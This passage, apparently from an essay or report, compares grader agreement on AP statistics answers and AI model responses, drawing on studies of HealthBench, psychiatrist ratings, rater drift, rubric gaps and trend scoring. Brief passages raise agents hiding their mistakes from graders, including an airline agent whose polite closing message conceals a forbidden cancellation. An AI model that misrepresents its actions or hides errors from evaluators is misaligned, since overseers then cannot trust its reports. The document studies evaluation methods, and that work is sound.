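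Evaluators can add terms to answer other questions. A term that combines grader and model shows whether an automated grader favors responses from its own model family. Another version treats people and automated graders as two groups, and estimates the gap between the groups and how much each grader differs from the rest of its group. The method is Bayesian, so it gives a range of plausible values for every term, which is especially useful when there are few scores.

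Differences in severity can also explain a low agreement figure. If one grader gives four responses 0, 1, 2 and 3 and another gives them 1, 2, 3 and 4, they never agree and their kappa is −0.23, although they rank the responses identically. Dubois and colleagues construct a larger case in which Krippendorff's alpha is below zero. Alpha rises substantially when they remove each grader's general tendency to score high or low, so most of the disagreement came from severity. They simulated all of their data, so their results show how the method works but not how large these effects are for real graders.

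*Rating the Raters* (Sachdeva and Boudol, 2026) used real scores, though for comments written by people and not for AI outputs. Nine language models rated social media comments for hatefulness, and the paper placed the models on a scale built from ratings by more than 11,000 people. Some models were more severe than others. On several questions their thresholds were out of order, so a step such as "strongly agree" didn't consistently have a higher bar than "agree". The models still agreed well with one another on some of those questions, so good agreement didn't mean they were using the scale properly.

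Adjusting published results this way calls for some caution. In *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) examine the family of models that includes Rasch's and warn that AI benchmark data often departs from the conditions of human testing. Researchers with three graders and 60 transcripts will probably learn more from comparing the graders' averages on a shared set than from estimating dozens of model terms.

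### High agreement and wrong scores

Disagreement sets a minimum on the number of errors. In the table of 100 answers, A and B differ on 24, so if every answer has one right score, at least 24 of their 200 scores, or 12 percent, are wrong. Their agreement on the other 76 doesn't limit the number of errors, because both graders may have made the same mistake on any of those answers.

Statistical models of grader severity have the same weakness, since they usually measure each grader against the others. If every grader believes the false statement in the clinic report, the model will give the report a high quality estimate, with no sign of leniency or unusual residuals. Hidden benchmarks with planted errors could still reveal the mistake.

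In the extreme case, 6 of 100 transcripts should fail and both graders pass all 100. Raw agreement and AC1 are both 1.00, and kappa is undefined because its formula divides zero by zero. Each grader scores 94 transcripts correctly but misses all 6 failures.

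## How agreement differs between student answers and model responses

Researchers have measured how closely graders agree on student answers and on model responses, but rarely with the same graders, rubric and measure of agreement, so we can't tell from the published figures which kind of work is harder to grade. Graders of model responses agree almost perfectly in some studies and barely at all in others, and much of that difference seems to come from what they have to judge under the rubric.

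### Student answers

The main evidence on AP free-response scores is old and comes from ETS. Bridgeman, Morgan and Wang (1996), in *Reliability of Advanced Placement Examinations*, found that inconsistency was a much greater problem than severity, and that variation from question to question was a greater problem still. A student who is good at probability but bad at designing studies will get a different total depending on which questions come up, even if Readers score every answer perfectly.

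Differences in severity can still change grades. *A Case for Adjusting Subjectively Rated Scores in the Advanced Placement Tests* (Longford, 1994) analyzed three AP subjects and calculated adjusted scores meant to minimize squared error. The adjustment changed the final grades of an appreciable percentage of students. Engelhard and Myford later estimated that adjusting for severity would have changed the grades of about 30 percent of English Literature students, and that it wouldn't have affected some groups more than others. These results are compatible with the first result because even a small difference between Readers can change the grade of a student near a grade boundary.

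There appears to be no public figure for how often AP Statistics Readers agree with each other. The nearest substitute is a Pennsylvania State University study, *Foundations for AI-Assisted Formative Assessment Feedback* by Lloyd, Beckman and colleagues, in which four people graded short answers from introductory statistics students. The rubric gives 2 for an essentially correct answer, 1 for a partially correct one and 0 for an incorrect one. *Developing Consistency Among Undergraduate Graders Scoring Open-Ended Statistics Tasks*, by Beckman, Burke and colleagues, describes this rubric as loosely modeled on AP grading.

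Three of the graders, an experienced instructor and two graduate students, finished all six tasks. Quadratic weighted kappa for each pair was between 0.79 and 0.83. Fleiss' kappa for all three, which gives no credit for near misses, was 0.70. A second experienced instructor graded only two of the tasks, with weighted kappas of 0.71 to 0.74 against the others. The first instructor, who wrote the rubric, also regraded some answers from seven years earlier. His new scores agreed with his old ones at 0.88, so there was limited room for other graders to agree with him more closely.

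It is hard to say whether AP Readers would do better or worse. They train longer and table leaders check their work, which should help. But they mark several parts of each answer and give it one of five possible scores, so they have more chances to differ.

Graders disagree even when they only have to mark answers correct or incorrect. In *Can Large Language Models Make the Grade?* (2024), qualified teachers marked school students' short answers this way and agreed 87 percent of the time, with a kappa of 0.75. They typically disagreed about answers that contained some correct information but left out something important or added something wrong. Under an AP rubric, such an answer would often get a P, and many of the rubric's scoring notes address these cases.

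Some testing programs publish their agreement figures. The Massachusetts Tests for Educator Licensure (MTEL), which people take to become teachers, list them for each written question. On four questions from two of the tests, the first two scorers gave the same score 67 to 77 percent of the time and were within one point at least 98.6 percent of the time. The estimated reliability of the two scores combined ranged from 0.75 to 0.86. If R is the combined reliability, the correlation between two single scores is R / (2 − R), or about 0.60 to 0.75. The question with the lowest exact agreement, 67.4 percent, had a higher reliability than one with 75.2 percent, so questions can rank differently on the two measures even within one program.

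### Two people and 120 agent transcripts

*When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) used transcripts much like the one in the clinic example. In them, an AI agent handled requests from simulated airline or retail customers and could change their bookings and orders. A policy document specified which changes were allowed. For instance, some airline customers asked to cancel a reservation when the policy didn't allow it.

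Im and a colleague independently judged, yes or no, whether the agent in each of 120 transcripts handled the request correctly, whether it followed the policy, and whether it was right in choosing to change the customer's records or leave them alone. They saw the policy, the full transcript and a list of the changes the agent made, but not the model's name or any automated verdict.

| Question | Raw agreement | Cohen's kappa | Gwet's AC1 |
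|---|---|---|---|
| Request handled correctly | 0.842 | 0.686 | 0.685 |
| Policy followed, first round | 0.650 | 0.317 | 0.315 |
| Policy followed, second round | 0.742 | 0.306 | 0.595 |
| Right decision about changing records | 0.750 | 0.477 | 0.526 |

Agreement on the policy question was so low in the first round that the two annotators met once, as they had planned for such a case, and settled on a narrower rule. Under this rule, an agent counted as following the policy if the final records complied with it, even if the agent had made and corrected a mistake along the way. Both annotators then independently judged all 120 transcripts again on this question.

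The number of disagreements fell from 42 to 31, but both annotators also called more transcripts compliant than before. This raised the agreement expected by chance from about 0.49 to 0.63, so kappa didn't improve. Only one set of counts fits the second-round figures. One annotator found a violation in 37 transcripts, the other found one in 20, and both found one in the same 13. They therefore disagreed on 31 of the 44 transcripts in which at least one of them found a violation.

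So the new rule did little to help the two find the same violations, and it also changed what they were measuring. Im cites a study of the same airline tasks by Rabinovich and colleagues, in which 8 to 17 percent of the calls that changed data involved a hidden policy violation even though the final records were correct. Under the narrower rule, most such violations would presumably count as compliance. An evaluator who cares how an agent reaches its result would need a separate question about that.

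In another meeting, the annotators resolved their remaining disagreements, wrote down their reasons, and added a rule for customers who confirm a request and then leave before the agent acts. The rule affected seven transcripts. It is a typical AP scoring note, except that an AP question team would try to write it before grading starts.

Agreement might be higher on ordinary transcripts, because Im chose the 120 transcripts partly based on how automated evaluators had disagreed about them, which probably brought in more difficult cases. But Im also designed the study, and the other annotator worked at the same company, so two strangers might agree less.

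### Physicians and other professionals

OpenAI's HealthBench has a much larger set of human judgments. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analyzed 60,896 of them, from 186 physicians. For each judgment, a physician decided whether a model's response met one criterion, such as seeking missing information or referring an emergency properly. Most of the 29,511 cases were judged by two physicians, and physicians disagreed on 22.5 percent of cases.

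The physicians marked 77 percent of criteria as met. Two people marking at random at that rate would disagree about 35 percent of the time, so kappa would be a little under 0.4. OpenAI's report gives agreement between physicians as 55 to 75 percent, on a measure that weights met and unmet criteria equally. This measure is lower than raw agreement when people agree less often about the rarer mark.

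*JHealthBench-L* (2026), an adaptation of HealthBench for Japan, had two physicians mark the same 911 items. They agreed on 75.6 percent, close to the figure for the original, but their kappa was higher, at 0.512. These figures imply that chance agreement was about 50 percent, so met and unmet marks were about equally common. The higher kappa is therefore not evidence that the Japanese physicians were better graders.

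In HealthBench, as at the AP Reading, most disagreement had causes other than graders' general severity. When Borgohain and Mariathas removed the votes of seven unusually harsh or lenient physicians, the disagreement rate fell by only 0.06 percentage points. General severity explained only 2.4 percent of the variation in physicians' marks, the criterion explained 15.8 percent, and the remaining 81.8 percent was specific to the case. Not all of that 81.8 percent is disagreement, because the analysis had no separate term for the quality of each response.

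In *GDPval*, experts compared unlabeled pieces of professional work and decided which was better. Two experts agreed 71 percent of the time. This figure doesn't measure how well they would agree on a rubric score, since two people can rate each piece almost the same and still prefer different ones.

People who write their own rubrics have even more room to differ. The three graders in *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* often gave the same response different amounts of partial credit. Their disagreements combine two decisions: what a good answer should contain, which the AP question team decides for all graders, and whether this response contains it.

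*MKA* (2026), which tests agents on professional tasks from start to finish, is at the other extreme. Three raters checked each criterion. Pairs of raters agreed 99.8 percent of the time, and all three agreed on 99.7 percent of criteria. The paper describes this as expected, because its rubrics cover facts such as whether a computed value is within a stated tolerance or a required field is present. About 70 percent of the marks were passes, so the raters didn't agree just because nearly everything passed.

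Agents' work can therefore be easy to grade consistently if the rubric consists of factual questions. In the clinic example, graders could check whether the agent "reports that 40 times are missing" rather than whether it "treats missing data responsibly". But it is hard to find factual questions that cover everything an evaluator cares about.

### Three psychiatrists who disagreed

In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), Jafari, Rust and colleagues argue that for some questions no such rubric will work, because the experts disagree about what a good response is. They had three psychiatrists rate 360 responses that four models gave to messages about mental health problems. Each psychiatrist scored every response from 1 to 5 on eight qualities, including correctness, empathy and the severity of potential harm. Before starting, the psychiatrists spent 90 minutes going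 through the scales and discussing practice ratings.

The main measure of agreement was the intraclass correlation, which estimates how much of the variation in single ratings comes from differences between the responses. It ranged from 0.087 to 0.295 on the eight qualities, and anything below 0.40 conventionally counts as poor. Even the average of all three psychiatrists' ratings would have a reliability of only 0.22 to 0.56. The psychiatrists also disagreed more on responses about suicide, where ratings were typically 0.60 points from the average, than on responses about attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), where they were typically 0.46 points from it.

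Agreement was lowest for "boundaries and ethical disclaimers", which covers whether the model is clear about its limits and recommends professional help. One psychiatrist, Expert C, gave 332 of the 360 responses a 2, while Expert A mostly gave scores from 3 to 5. Of the 170 responses that Expert A rated 4, Expert C rated 163 as 2.

In interviews after the ratings, each psychiatrist described a different approach. Expert A first asked whether a response could hurt someone, and was fairly satisfied if it couldn't. Expert B worried that a safe but cold response would make people close the chat and not try again. Expert C emphasized the user's culture and circumstances, which the model usually can't know, and so wanted the model to state explicitly that it was an AI and not a professional. Expert A thought it was enough for the response to suggest professional help and not claim to be therapy.

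Jafari and colleagues give three reasons why adjudication, in which experts discuss their disagreements and settle on a final score, wouldn't solve this. The psychiatrists had already calibrated, and much more discussion might make them conform instead of judging independently. They also hadn't misunderstood the rubric, so agreement would require at least one of them to give up a reasonable clinical view. Finally, adjudication assumes that there is a correct answer to find, but Expert B said that there is no equivalent of a blood test for identifying a good response.

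The researchers object to averaging for similar reasons. Expert A's average for boundaries was 3.8 and Expert C's was 2.1, which average to about 3. On the rubric, a 3 means a partial disclaimer in a response that is still mildly over-directive. Neither psychiatrist thought this described the typical response. They recommend that experts state their clinical approach before they start rating, and that evaluators keep each expert's ratings separate.

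The argument that the disagreement about disclaimers was consistent and deliberate is convincing, since a score two points lower on 163 of the same 170 responses can't be an accident. Better rules might still have prevented it, because the rubric supports both readings. It describes a 2 as "No disclaimer; oversteps into diagnosis or treatment plans." Many responses may have lacked a disclaimer without overstepping, and these don't fit any level well. Expert C could fairly choose 2 because the disclaimer was missing, and Expert A could choose 4 because the response recommended professional care. With separate yes-or-no items for the disclaimer and overstepping, they could have agreed on both facts and still disagreed about how much each matters.

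Some of the other evidence for three consistent philosophies is also weaker than it looks. The researchers say Expert C saw the responses as less adequate and more harmful. They base the claim about harm on C's ratings on the two harm scales, 4.73 and 4.78, which were the highest. But a 5 on the published rubric means no foreseeable harm, so if the psychiatrists followed it, C considered the responses safer than the others did. The psychiatrists were also interviewed after they rated the responses, so their explanations may be neater than their reasoning was at the time. Since nobody rated a response twice, the study can't show how much of the disagreement was ordinary inconsistency.

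An AP question team can settle a disagreement by choosing a rule, without having to discover the right answer. It did this for missing units in the grass buffer question, and students and teachers can read the rule afterward. Nobody has similar authority over how an AI should talk to a suicidal person. A developer can still choose a rule, but Jafari and colleagues are right that the developer should then say whose judgment it represents.

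### Do clearer rules help?

Agreement was much better in a second study of mental health conversations, *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (Bentley, Belli and colleagues, 2026). It tested a rubric with five aspects of safety, such as whether a chatbot detects signs of suicide risk and guides the user to human care. The rubric settles the question that divided Experts A and C by specifying how serious each failing is, so clinicians don't have to decide for themselves. For example, a chatbot that doesn't disclose that it is an AI is "suboptimal" but has low potential for harm, while one that diagnoses the user has high potential for harm.

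The clinicians also filled in a form with 30 specific items, and their answers determined the rating for each aspect. Three clinicians independently rated each of 90 simulated conversations. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.77, and all three gave the same rating in 336 of 450 cases. Any two clinicians agreed about 83 percent of the time.

In 63 of the 229 disagreements between pairs of clinicians, one chose the best rating and the other the worst. The scoring rule may be partly responsible, because the most serious problem on the form decides the rating. If one clinician sees a single serious failure that another misses or excuses, their ratings end up at opposite ends of the scale. Part B of the clinic rubric works the same way.

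Factors besides the form may have contributed to the difference between the two studies. Bentley and colleagues and their raters all worked for Spring Health, the company that developed the benchmark, and may already have shared an approach. The raters also received feedback after every 30 conversations. About 31 percent of the ratings were in the best category and 24 percent in the worst, and such a wide spread tends to raise alpha. Still, the Bentley study shows that experienced clinicians can apply a common safety standard in the area where the three psychiatrists disagreed most.

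Beckman and colleagues compared agreement among statistics graders at Penn State before and after training. In 2025, four undergraduates and an instructor began with a common arrangement in large courses, in which they wrote a model solution, discussed it briefly and graded answers from 0 to 2. The whole group's agreement was 0.69 on AC2, a version of Gwet's measure that gives credit for near misses. Group agreement was clearly higher by the fifth day, after the undergraduates had watched a webinar on rubrics, practiced with rubrics of their own and received a detailed one from the instructor. Three of the four undergraduates agreed better with the instructor than on the first day, and the fourth, who had the most experience with statistics, had agreed well from the start.

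The undergraduates found decisions easier with a rubric but felt they were stricter, because they had less room to give students the benefit of the doubt. The rubric and the practice came in the same week, so the researchers can't tell which made the difference, though this hardly matters for an evaluator who plans to provide both.

Given the results of Im's second round, though, an evaluator who changes a rule should check whether graders now find the same failures, not only whether they disagree less often.

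### Long transcripts and hidden errors

A transcript is usually much longer than an AP answer. In Im's sample, the median length was 11,797 characters, or roughly 2,000 words, and the longest transcript was more than twice that. The evidence on whether length leads to disagreement is mixed. In HealthBench, the length of a response was not significantly related to whether physicians disagreed. In the suicide study's practice ratings, clinicians were less consistent about chatbots that gave longer replies covering several things at once. In the main ratings they agreed most on GPT-4o, but with only 30 conversations per chatbot, the differences in agreement may be due to chance.

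The number of separate things to judge may matter more to agreement than the number of words. A long response that repeats one point is tedious to grade but not difficult. But a grader reading an agent's log may need to remember a rule from the policy and notice that the agent broke it 20 messages later.

When graders can easily miss an error, agreement becomes hard to interpret. Suppose that a transcript contains one serious error that should make it fail, and that each of two graders has the same chance of noticing it, independently of the other:

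| Chance that each grader notices | Both notice | Only one notices | Neither notices | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 81% | 18% | 1% | 82% |
| 70% | 49% | 42% | 9% | 58% |
| 50% | 25% | 50% | 25% | 50% |
| 30% | 9% | 42% | 49% | 58% |
| 10% | 1% | 18% | 81% | 82% |

Graders agree with each other as often when they nearly always miss an error as when they nearly always notice it. If agents become better at hiding their mistakes, agreement may fall at first and then rise, even though the grading keeps getting worse. AP Readers rarely face this problem, because they have no log to check.

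The problem is worst when an agent's closing message gives the wrong impression of what it did. In one of Im's examples, the agent cancels an airline reservation it should have left alone, the conversation ends politely, and an automated grader passes it. The human annotators confirmed 11 such forbidden changes in the sample, but their packets listed every change the agent had made, so their results don't show how many of these changes people would find on their own in the log. Giving graders such a list is an easy precaution, at least for actions software can identify automatically.

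Fluent writing could also hide errors. The school teachers disagreed mostly about answers that mixed correct and incorrect content, and a model can surround a mistake with many correct sentences. Physicians agreed on clearly good and clearly bad responses and disagreed about those in between. That is partly true by definition, because a response they disagree about can't have a pass rate near 0 or 100 percent. None of these studies gave graders the same error in fluent and clumsy wording, or with and without a confident tone, so it is plausible but unproven that fluency is a main reason people disagree about model responses.

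### Questions with no settled answer

HealthBench allows a more direct test of whether people disagree because the question has no settled answer. In a separate process, physicians had labeled some of its conversations as uncertain, either because the user had left out important information or phrased the question ambiguously, or because medicine has no clear answer. Borgohain and Mariathas compared both types with conversations that involved no uncertainty.

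Missing information or ambiguous wording multiplied the odds of disagreement by 2.55. Genuine medical uncertainty had no measurable effect, with an odds ratio of 1.01. Physicians can agree on what makes a response good even when the medical question has no settled answer. They may all think, for example, that the model should explain that the evidence is unclear and describe the options.

When information is missing, each grader has to fill it in. In explaining how the same response could be perfect for one patient and harmful for another, Expert B in the psychiatrists' study said, "I might imagine a different person than you do." AP questions rarely have this problem, because the exam committee writes the whole situation and every Reader has the same one in mind. Evaluators who write their own test conversations could likewise give graders the user's age, history and circumstances, even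 if the model doesn't see them. But the graders would then be judging the response for that one user, while a real chatbot has to answer without knowing who is asking.

Most of the disagreement in HealthBench has no known cause. Missing information explained only about 3 percent of the variation, and the medical specialty, the wording of the criterion and the length of the response explained less or none of it.

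### The same graders for people and models

The best way to find out whether model responses are harder to grade would be to give the same graders a mix of unlabeled human and model work. *GDPval* comes close, since its experts compared human and model work without labels. But each judgment compared one with the other, so the 71 percent agreement can't be separated into one rate for human work and another for model work.

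*A bilingual AI audiologist built through rubric-guided closed-loop engineering outperforms human audiologists* (2026) has a more suitable design. Four audiologists scored simulated consultations in Chinese and English that either an AI system or a human audiologist had conducted. Two of the four scored each consultation independently, without knowing who had conducted it, and each scorer received a balanced mix of AI and human consultations. Researchers can therefore calculate agreement separately for the AI and human consultations, with the same scorers and rubric.

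Even then, graders may recognize a model's style without a label and apply different standards. Weighted kappa could also be lower for the AI consultations merely because they vary less in quality, so researchers would have to report exact agreement and the average gap between scores as well.

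## Keeping the standard the same over time

A 3 on the last day of the AP Reading should mean the same as a 3 on the first day. The standard can shift because readers gradually change how they apply an unchanged rubric (reader drift), or because the leaders change the rubric or its accepted interpretation after grading has begun (rubric drift). AI evaluators have both problems, often over months instead of a week.

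### Readers who change during the week

Ordinary scores rarely reveal reader drift. Most answers get only one score, so if a Reader's average falls on Thursday, the scores don't show whether the Reader became harsher or Thursday's answers were weaker. In *Monitoring Reader Performance and DRIFT*, Wolfe, Myford and colleagues (2007) addressed this problem by planting essays with known scores in a live English Literature Reading. A panel of very experienced Readers chose the essays and agreed on the scores. Ordinary Readers received copies during the week, and the researchers recorded when each Reader started and finished every packet. The shared essays allowed the researchers to compare Readers who otherwise had no work in common.

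The study looked for three kinds of change. A Reader might become harsher or more lenient. A Reader might become less accurate, with scores that stray further from the panel's in both directions. Or a Reader might use the scale differently, for example by giving more middle scores when tired. A Reader who stops giving 0s and 4s can keep the same average, so a table leader who watches only averages would miss this change.

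Myford and Wolfe (2009), in *Monitoring Rater Performance Over Time*, applied a many-facet Rasch model to the 2002 English Literature exam and found the two less obvious changes. Some Readers' accuracy changed significantly as scoring went on, and others changed how they used the scale. We should expect a few such results by chance, since a test at the 5 percent level flags about five of every 100 Readers who haven't changed. Researchers can look for changes in severity with the same kind of model by estimating each Reader's severity separately for each day, which replaces the single term ρⱼ for Reader j with a term ρⱼₜ for each day t.

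*Rater characteristics, response content, and scoring contexts* describes a large writing assessment in which raters' average accuracy didn't change over time, but individual raters' accuracy varied significantly from day to day. Raters were slightly less accurate on evening shifts than on day shifts. Those working at home did about as well as those at a scoring site, which is reassuring for the AP program's move to home grading.

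Individual drift is hard to catch quickly, even with hidden benchmarks. A Reader who grades 1,100 answers in five days, with one benchmark per 25 answers, sees about nine benchmarks a day. Suppose a leader steps in whenever a Reader gets three or more of the nine wrong. The leader will step in on about 40 percent of days if the Reader's accuracy has fallen from 90 to 75 percent, and on about 5 percent of days if it is still 90 percent. Pooling several days gives better evidence, but by then the Reader has graded several hundred more answers.

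It is also unclear how well feedback works. Hoskens and Wilson (2001), in *Real-Time Feedback on Rater Drift in Constructed-Response Items*, gave table leaders information about their raters' severity during scoring. The raters drifted toward the average, but the planned comparison with raters who got no feedback failed, probably because the table leaders influenced one another, so the study can't show that the feedback was responsible. Moving toward the average also isn't always an improvement. If most of a group is too lenient, a correct grader who moves toward the others becomes less accurate, even though agreement rises.

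Some kinds of rater drift are easier to correct than others. Park (2011), in *Rater Drift in Constructed Response Scoring via Latent Class Signal Detection Theory*, found that changes in severity had little effect on how accurately a statistical model classified answers, while changes in how well raters distinguished good work from bad had a larger effect. Such a model can estimate severity and adjust for it. Most AI evaluations report plain averages, which don't make this adjustment, so both kinds of drift can distort their results.

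### Correct answers the rubric missed

Jeanine Pfeiffer, who graded AP Environmental Science for four years, described rubric drift in Undark. A 2021 question asked students to name one natural mechanism of soil erosion. Pfeiffer imagines a rubric that accepts wind and flowing water but doesn't mention wildfire. A Reader who sees "wildfire" can mark it wrong or ask a supervisor. If the supervisors accept the answer, they add it to the rubric, but nobody regrades the earlier papers. Students whose papers are graded later in the week therefore have an advantage.

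The wildfire case is hypothetical because Pfeiffer had signed an agreement not to discuss real answers, but she wrote that she had seen similar cases and that other Readers had told her about others. She proposed keeping university instructors on call to review unexpected answers and having the scoring software find and rescore earlier papers whenever the rubric changes.

Suppose 3 percent of students give a correct answer that is missing from the rubric. The answer is worth one point, and the leaders add it after Readers have graded 40 percent of the papers. About 1.2 percent of students then lose a point they earned, or roughly 3,200 people in an exam the size of AP Statistics in 2025. The average score rises by only 0.03 points after the change, so the leaders would probably never notice the rise in their daily figures.

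One reader of the essay argued in the comments that a missing answer would hardly affect a student's total, since the exam also has a multiple-choice section. In AP Statistics up to 2026, one point on an ordinary free-response question was worth just under 2 percent of the exam score, so the argument holds for most students but not for those close to a grade boundary.

A Biology Reader since 1996 disagreed with Pfeiffer more directly. After grading well over 30,000 answers, this Reader had never seen a student write something the rubric didn't cover, and credited the days of preparation before grading. But the same comment describes a colleague who apparently thought the rubric had left something out. The colleague objected loudly when the leaders rejected a suggestion, until the question leader replied, "I am the boss and I said no".

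Another commenter guessed that rubrics in mathematics and the older sciences are more complete, because those subjects change less and students rely less on general knowledge. Wayne Camara of the College Board, in *Automated Scoring and Rater Drift* (2010), lists subjective rubrics among the things that increase the risk of drift in grading, along with long scoring periods and pressure to score quickly.

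Statistics questions are probably less likely to draw answers that the rubric writers didn't anticipate. Many parts have one correct number, and many rubric components describe an idea that students can express in any words, such as comparing the centers of two distributions. Pfeiffer's example instead asked students to pick from an open-ended list, and rubric writers can't be sure they have thought of everything on such a list. But a statistics question can also ask for a possible source of bias or a reason to prefer one study design, and the investigative task deliberately puts students in an unfamiliar situation. AP Statistics leaders sometimes send out "board notes" during the week, which shows that they don't settle everything in advance.

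A valid answer missing from the rubric can distort scores much more in an AI evaluation than on an exam. An unusual but valid method might occur to 3 percent of students, whereas one model might use it in 60 percent of its transcripts. If graders take off a point each time, that model's average falls by 0.6 points, while a model that never uses the method loses nothing. But the remedy Pfeiffer wanted is fairly easy here. If graders record a mark for every rubric item, evaluators can find all the transcripts that failed the affected item and regrade only those.

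*RubricCraft* (2026) describes software that looks for gaps in a rubric. AI agents attempt the same task many times, and the system compares the attempts. When many fail a criterion, it re-examines the evidence to decide whether the attempts are wrong or the criterion is flawed. It also looks for important differences that no criterion covers, such as one attempt using a formula where another used a constant. An AP question team does something similar when it tests its draft rubric.

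### Criteria that change as people grade

People who evaluate AI often start with much less than a draft rubric. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar and colleagues (2024) watched people develop criteria for checking a model's outputs. The participants needed criteria to grade, but they had to grade some outputs before they knew what their criteria were. Grading then led them to change or refine the criteria, a process Shankar and colleagues named criteria drift.

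Some participants did the opposite and gave an output a bad grade to stay consistent with their earlier grades, although they didn't think it was bad. An AP Reader who did this would be doing the job well, since the leaders have already decided on the standard, but somebody who is still working out the standard only preserves an early mistake by doing the same.

*Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024) raises the possibility that criteria drift, even when it looks like learning, comes from people fitting their criteria too closely to the outputs they happen to see. When domain experts and ordinary users reviewed real outputs, they added new criteria, but some of their earlier themes became less common, perhaps because the concrete examples narrowed their attention. Language models that wrote criteria also tended to base them on the outputs they were shown.

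In the clinic example, a grader who has just read five reports with unreported blanks will probably add an item about missing data, which improves the rubric. The same grader might drop an item about other possible causes because all five reports mentioned them, even though the next model's reports may not. An evaluator can avoid this by deleting an item only for a reason that would still apply if the next batch of transcripts were very different.

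### When the answer key is wrong

A grading standard can change even when a question has only one right answer. In *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra and colleagues (2026) tested AI agents on 50 unpublished, research-level problems in theoretical physics, each with a checkable answer. The best agent, GPT-6 Astra, could search the literature and run its own code, and it got 49 right. Several answers that the evaluators had first marked wrong turned out to be right, because the model had found errors in the human solutions.

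These corrections matter more as models improve. Suppose the key to a 50-question test has two wrong answers. A weak model that gets 20 other questions wrong will appear to fail 22, and errors in the key account for only 9 percent of those failures. For a strong model that gets just one other question wrong, they account for two of its three apparent failures.

Rechecking only the failures can't lower a score, though. If the model makes the same mistake as the people who wrote the key, its answer matches the key and nobody rechecks it. Correcting the key only for the model that exposed the error is also unfair, because an older model may have given the same correct answer months earlier and lost credit for it, like a student who wrote "wildfire" on Monday. After any correction, evaluators should rescore every model they intend to compare, which takes almost no work if they have saved the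 answers.

### Grading 180 transcripts twice

A rubric for transcripts is harder to correct afterward, because people may have to read everything again. *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in which the graders reread every transcript. The study had 180 transcripts, 60 from each of three models, written under four different sets of instructions. Two trained graders, who didn't know which instructions the model had received, scored each transcript from 0 to 2 on three qualities: whether the model clarified a vague request, let the user steer the process, and helped the user check the answer.

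After scoring everything once, the coders discussed the cases they had scored differently. In one, a model said it would work "in three steps" and then immediately carried out all three. One coder gave it a 2 for letting the user confirm a plan, and the other gave it a 1. They agreed that confirming a plan requires a pause for the user's reply, so the score became a 1. In another case, a model warned that drug interactions depend on kidney function, which it couldn't check. The coders tightened the definition of a 2 to require that the model state both something it can't verify and a consequence of it, and decided that this warning qualified.

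The coders then independently rescored all 180 transcripts under the new definitions, still without knowing which instructions had produced each one. As a result, no model or set of instructions could gain an advantage from when the coders read its transcripts. Pfeiffer found that the AP Reading lacked this rescoring step.

The second round is less useful as a test of the new definitions. The coders had already read the same transcripts and discussed the hardest ones, so they may have agreed partly from memory. The published agreement figures come from this round, with kappas from 0.64 to 1.00 wherever kappa could be calculated. They don't measure how much the new wording helped. Fresh transcripts would have been a better test of whether the coders could apply the definitions to cases they hadn't discussed.

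The two coders still differed on 26 of 540 scores, and 20 of those were for one model, GPT-4o. Vishwarupe and colleagues used the lower score whenever the coders differed. This is simple and avoids another discussion, but it lowers scores most for the model that graders find hardest to agree on. If every disagreement was by one point, GPT-4o's average is about 0.06 points lower, on a scale of 0 to 2, than if they had averaged the two scores. The difference is small here, but it would grow with the number of disagreements.

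### Trend scoring

Even when the rubric stays fixed, graders in June may apply it differently from graders in January. To check for this, testing programs use trend scoring, in which graders in a later session regrade some responses from an earlier one. Donoghue and Sgammato (2025), in *Using Ordinal Rescore Measures to Monitor Rater Drift*, explain why the average score can change for reasons other than the graders, even though the responses are the same.

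Suppose that in the first session, 200 answers got a 1 and 800 got a 2. Graders sometimes make mistakes, so a second grader would give a 2 to 20 percent of the answers that first got a 1, and a 1 to 5 percent of those that first got a 2. If every answer gets a second reading, 40 answers move up (20 percent of 200) and 40 move down (5 percent of 800), so the average stays the same, and the graders are equally strict both times.

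Now suppose that the organizers of the later session regrade 100 answers with each score, because they want to check both equally well. The graders still behave exactly as before, so 20 of the 1s become 2s and 5 of the 2s become 1s. The average change is

(20 − 5) / 200 = 0.075

The graders appear to have become more lenient by 0.075 points, although their standard has not changed. An ordinary paired t-test gives t ≈ 3.1, which would convince most researchers that the drift is real.

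The false rise comes from how the organizers choose answers to regrade. Since most answers deserve a 2, a score of 1 is more likely than a score of 2 to be a mistake. If each reading is wrong about 4 percent of the time, about 17 percent of the answers with a 1 deserve a 2, but only about 1 percent of those with a 2 deserve a 1. A second reading will correct many of these mistakes, mostly by raising the score. By regrading equal numbers of 1s and 2s, the organizers make the 1s half of the sample instead of a fifth, so they see too many upward corrections.

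If they regrade 200 answers in the original 20-to-80 mix, the score rises for 8 of the 40 answers that had a 1 and falls for 8 of the 160 that had a 2. The average change is zero, as it should be.

The organizers can also keep the equal numbers and compare the later regrading with second readings from the first session, separately for each original score. In the first session, 20 percent of the 1s got a 2 on the second reading. In the later session, 20 percent get a 2 again, so the difference is zero. The share of 2s that get a 1 is 5 percent both times, so that difference is also zero. Mistakes in the first score affect both comparisons equally and cancel out.

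This method still detects real drift. Suppose the later graders are more lenient, and score 30 percent of the original 1s as 2s and only 3 percent of the original 2s as 1s. Compared with the second readings from the first session, the average has risen by 0.10 points for answers that first got a 1 and by 0.02 points for answers that first got a 2. Weighting these by the original shares of 1s and 2s gives an overall rise of 0.2 × 0.10 + 0.8 × 0.02 = 0.036 points.

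| Method | Estimate with no drift | Estimate with more lenient graders |
|---|---|---|
| Average change, 100 answers with each score | 0.075 | 0.135 |
| Average change, 20-to-80 mix | 0 | 0.036 |
| Comparison with first-session second readings, any mix | 0 | 0.036 |

Donoghue and Sgammato tested these methods in a large simulation, with 50 to 1,000 responses and two to five possible scores. When there was no drift, the usual paired test gave far too many false alarms if the sample had equal numbers of each score, but worked properly if the sample matched the original mix. Comparing with the first session's second readings kept the average false alarm rate at around 2 percent or lower whatever the mix. The most powerful version weighted each original score by how common it was, as in the example.

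Organizers still have a good reason to regrade extra answers with uncommon scores. If only 3 percent of answers got a 4, a proportional sample of 100 contains about three of them, too few to show whether graders misunderstand what a 4 requires. NAEP, the US survey of what students know, therefore mixes equal and proportional sampling, according to Donoghue and Sgammato. AI evaluators who care about rare failures will want to do the same. That is safe only if they have second readings from the first session, which they can't collect once the original graders have moved on.

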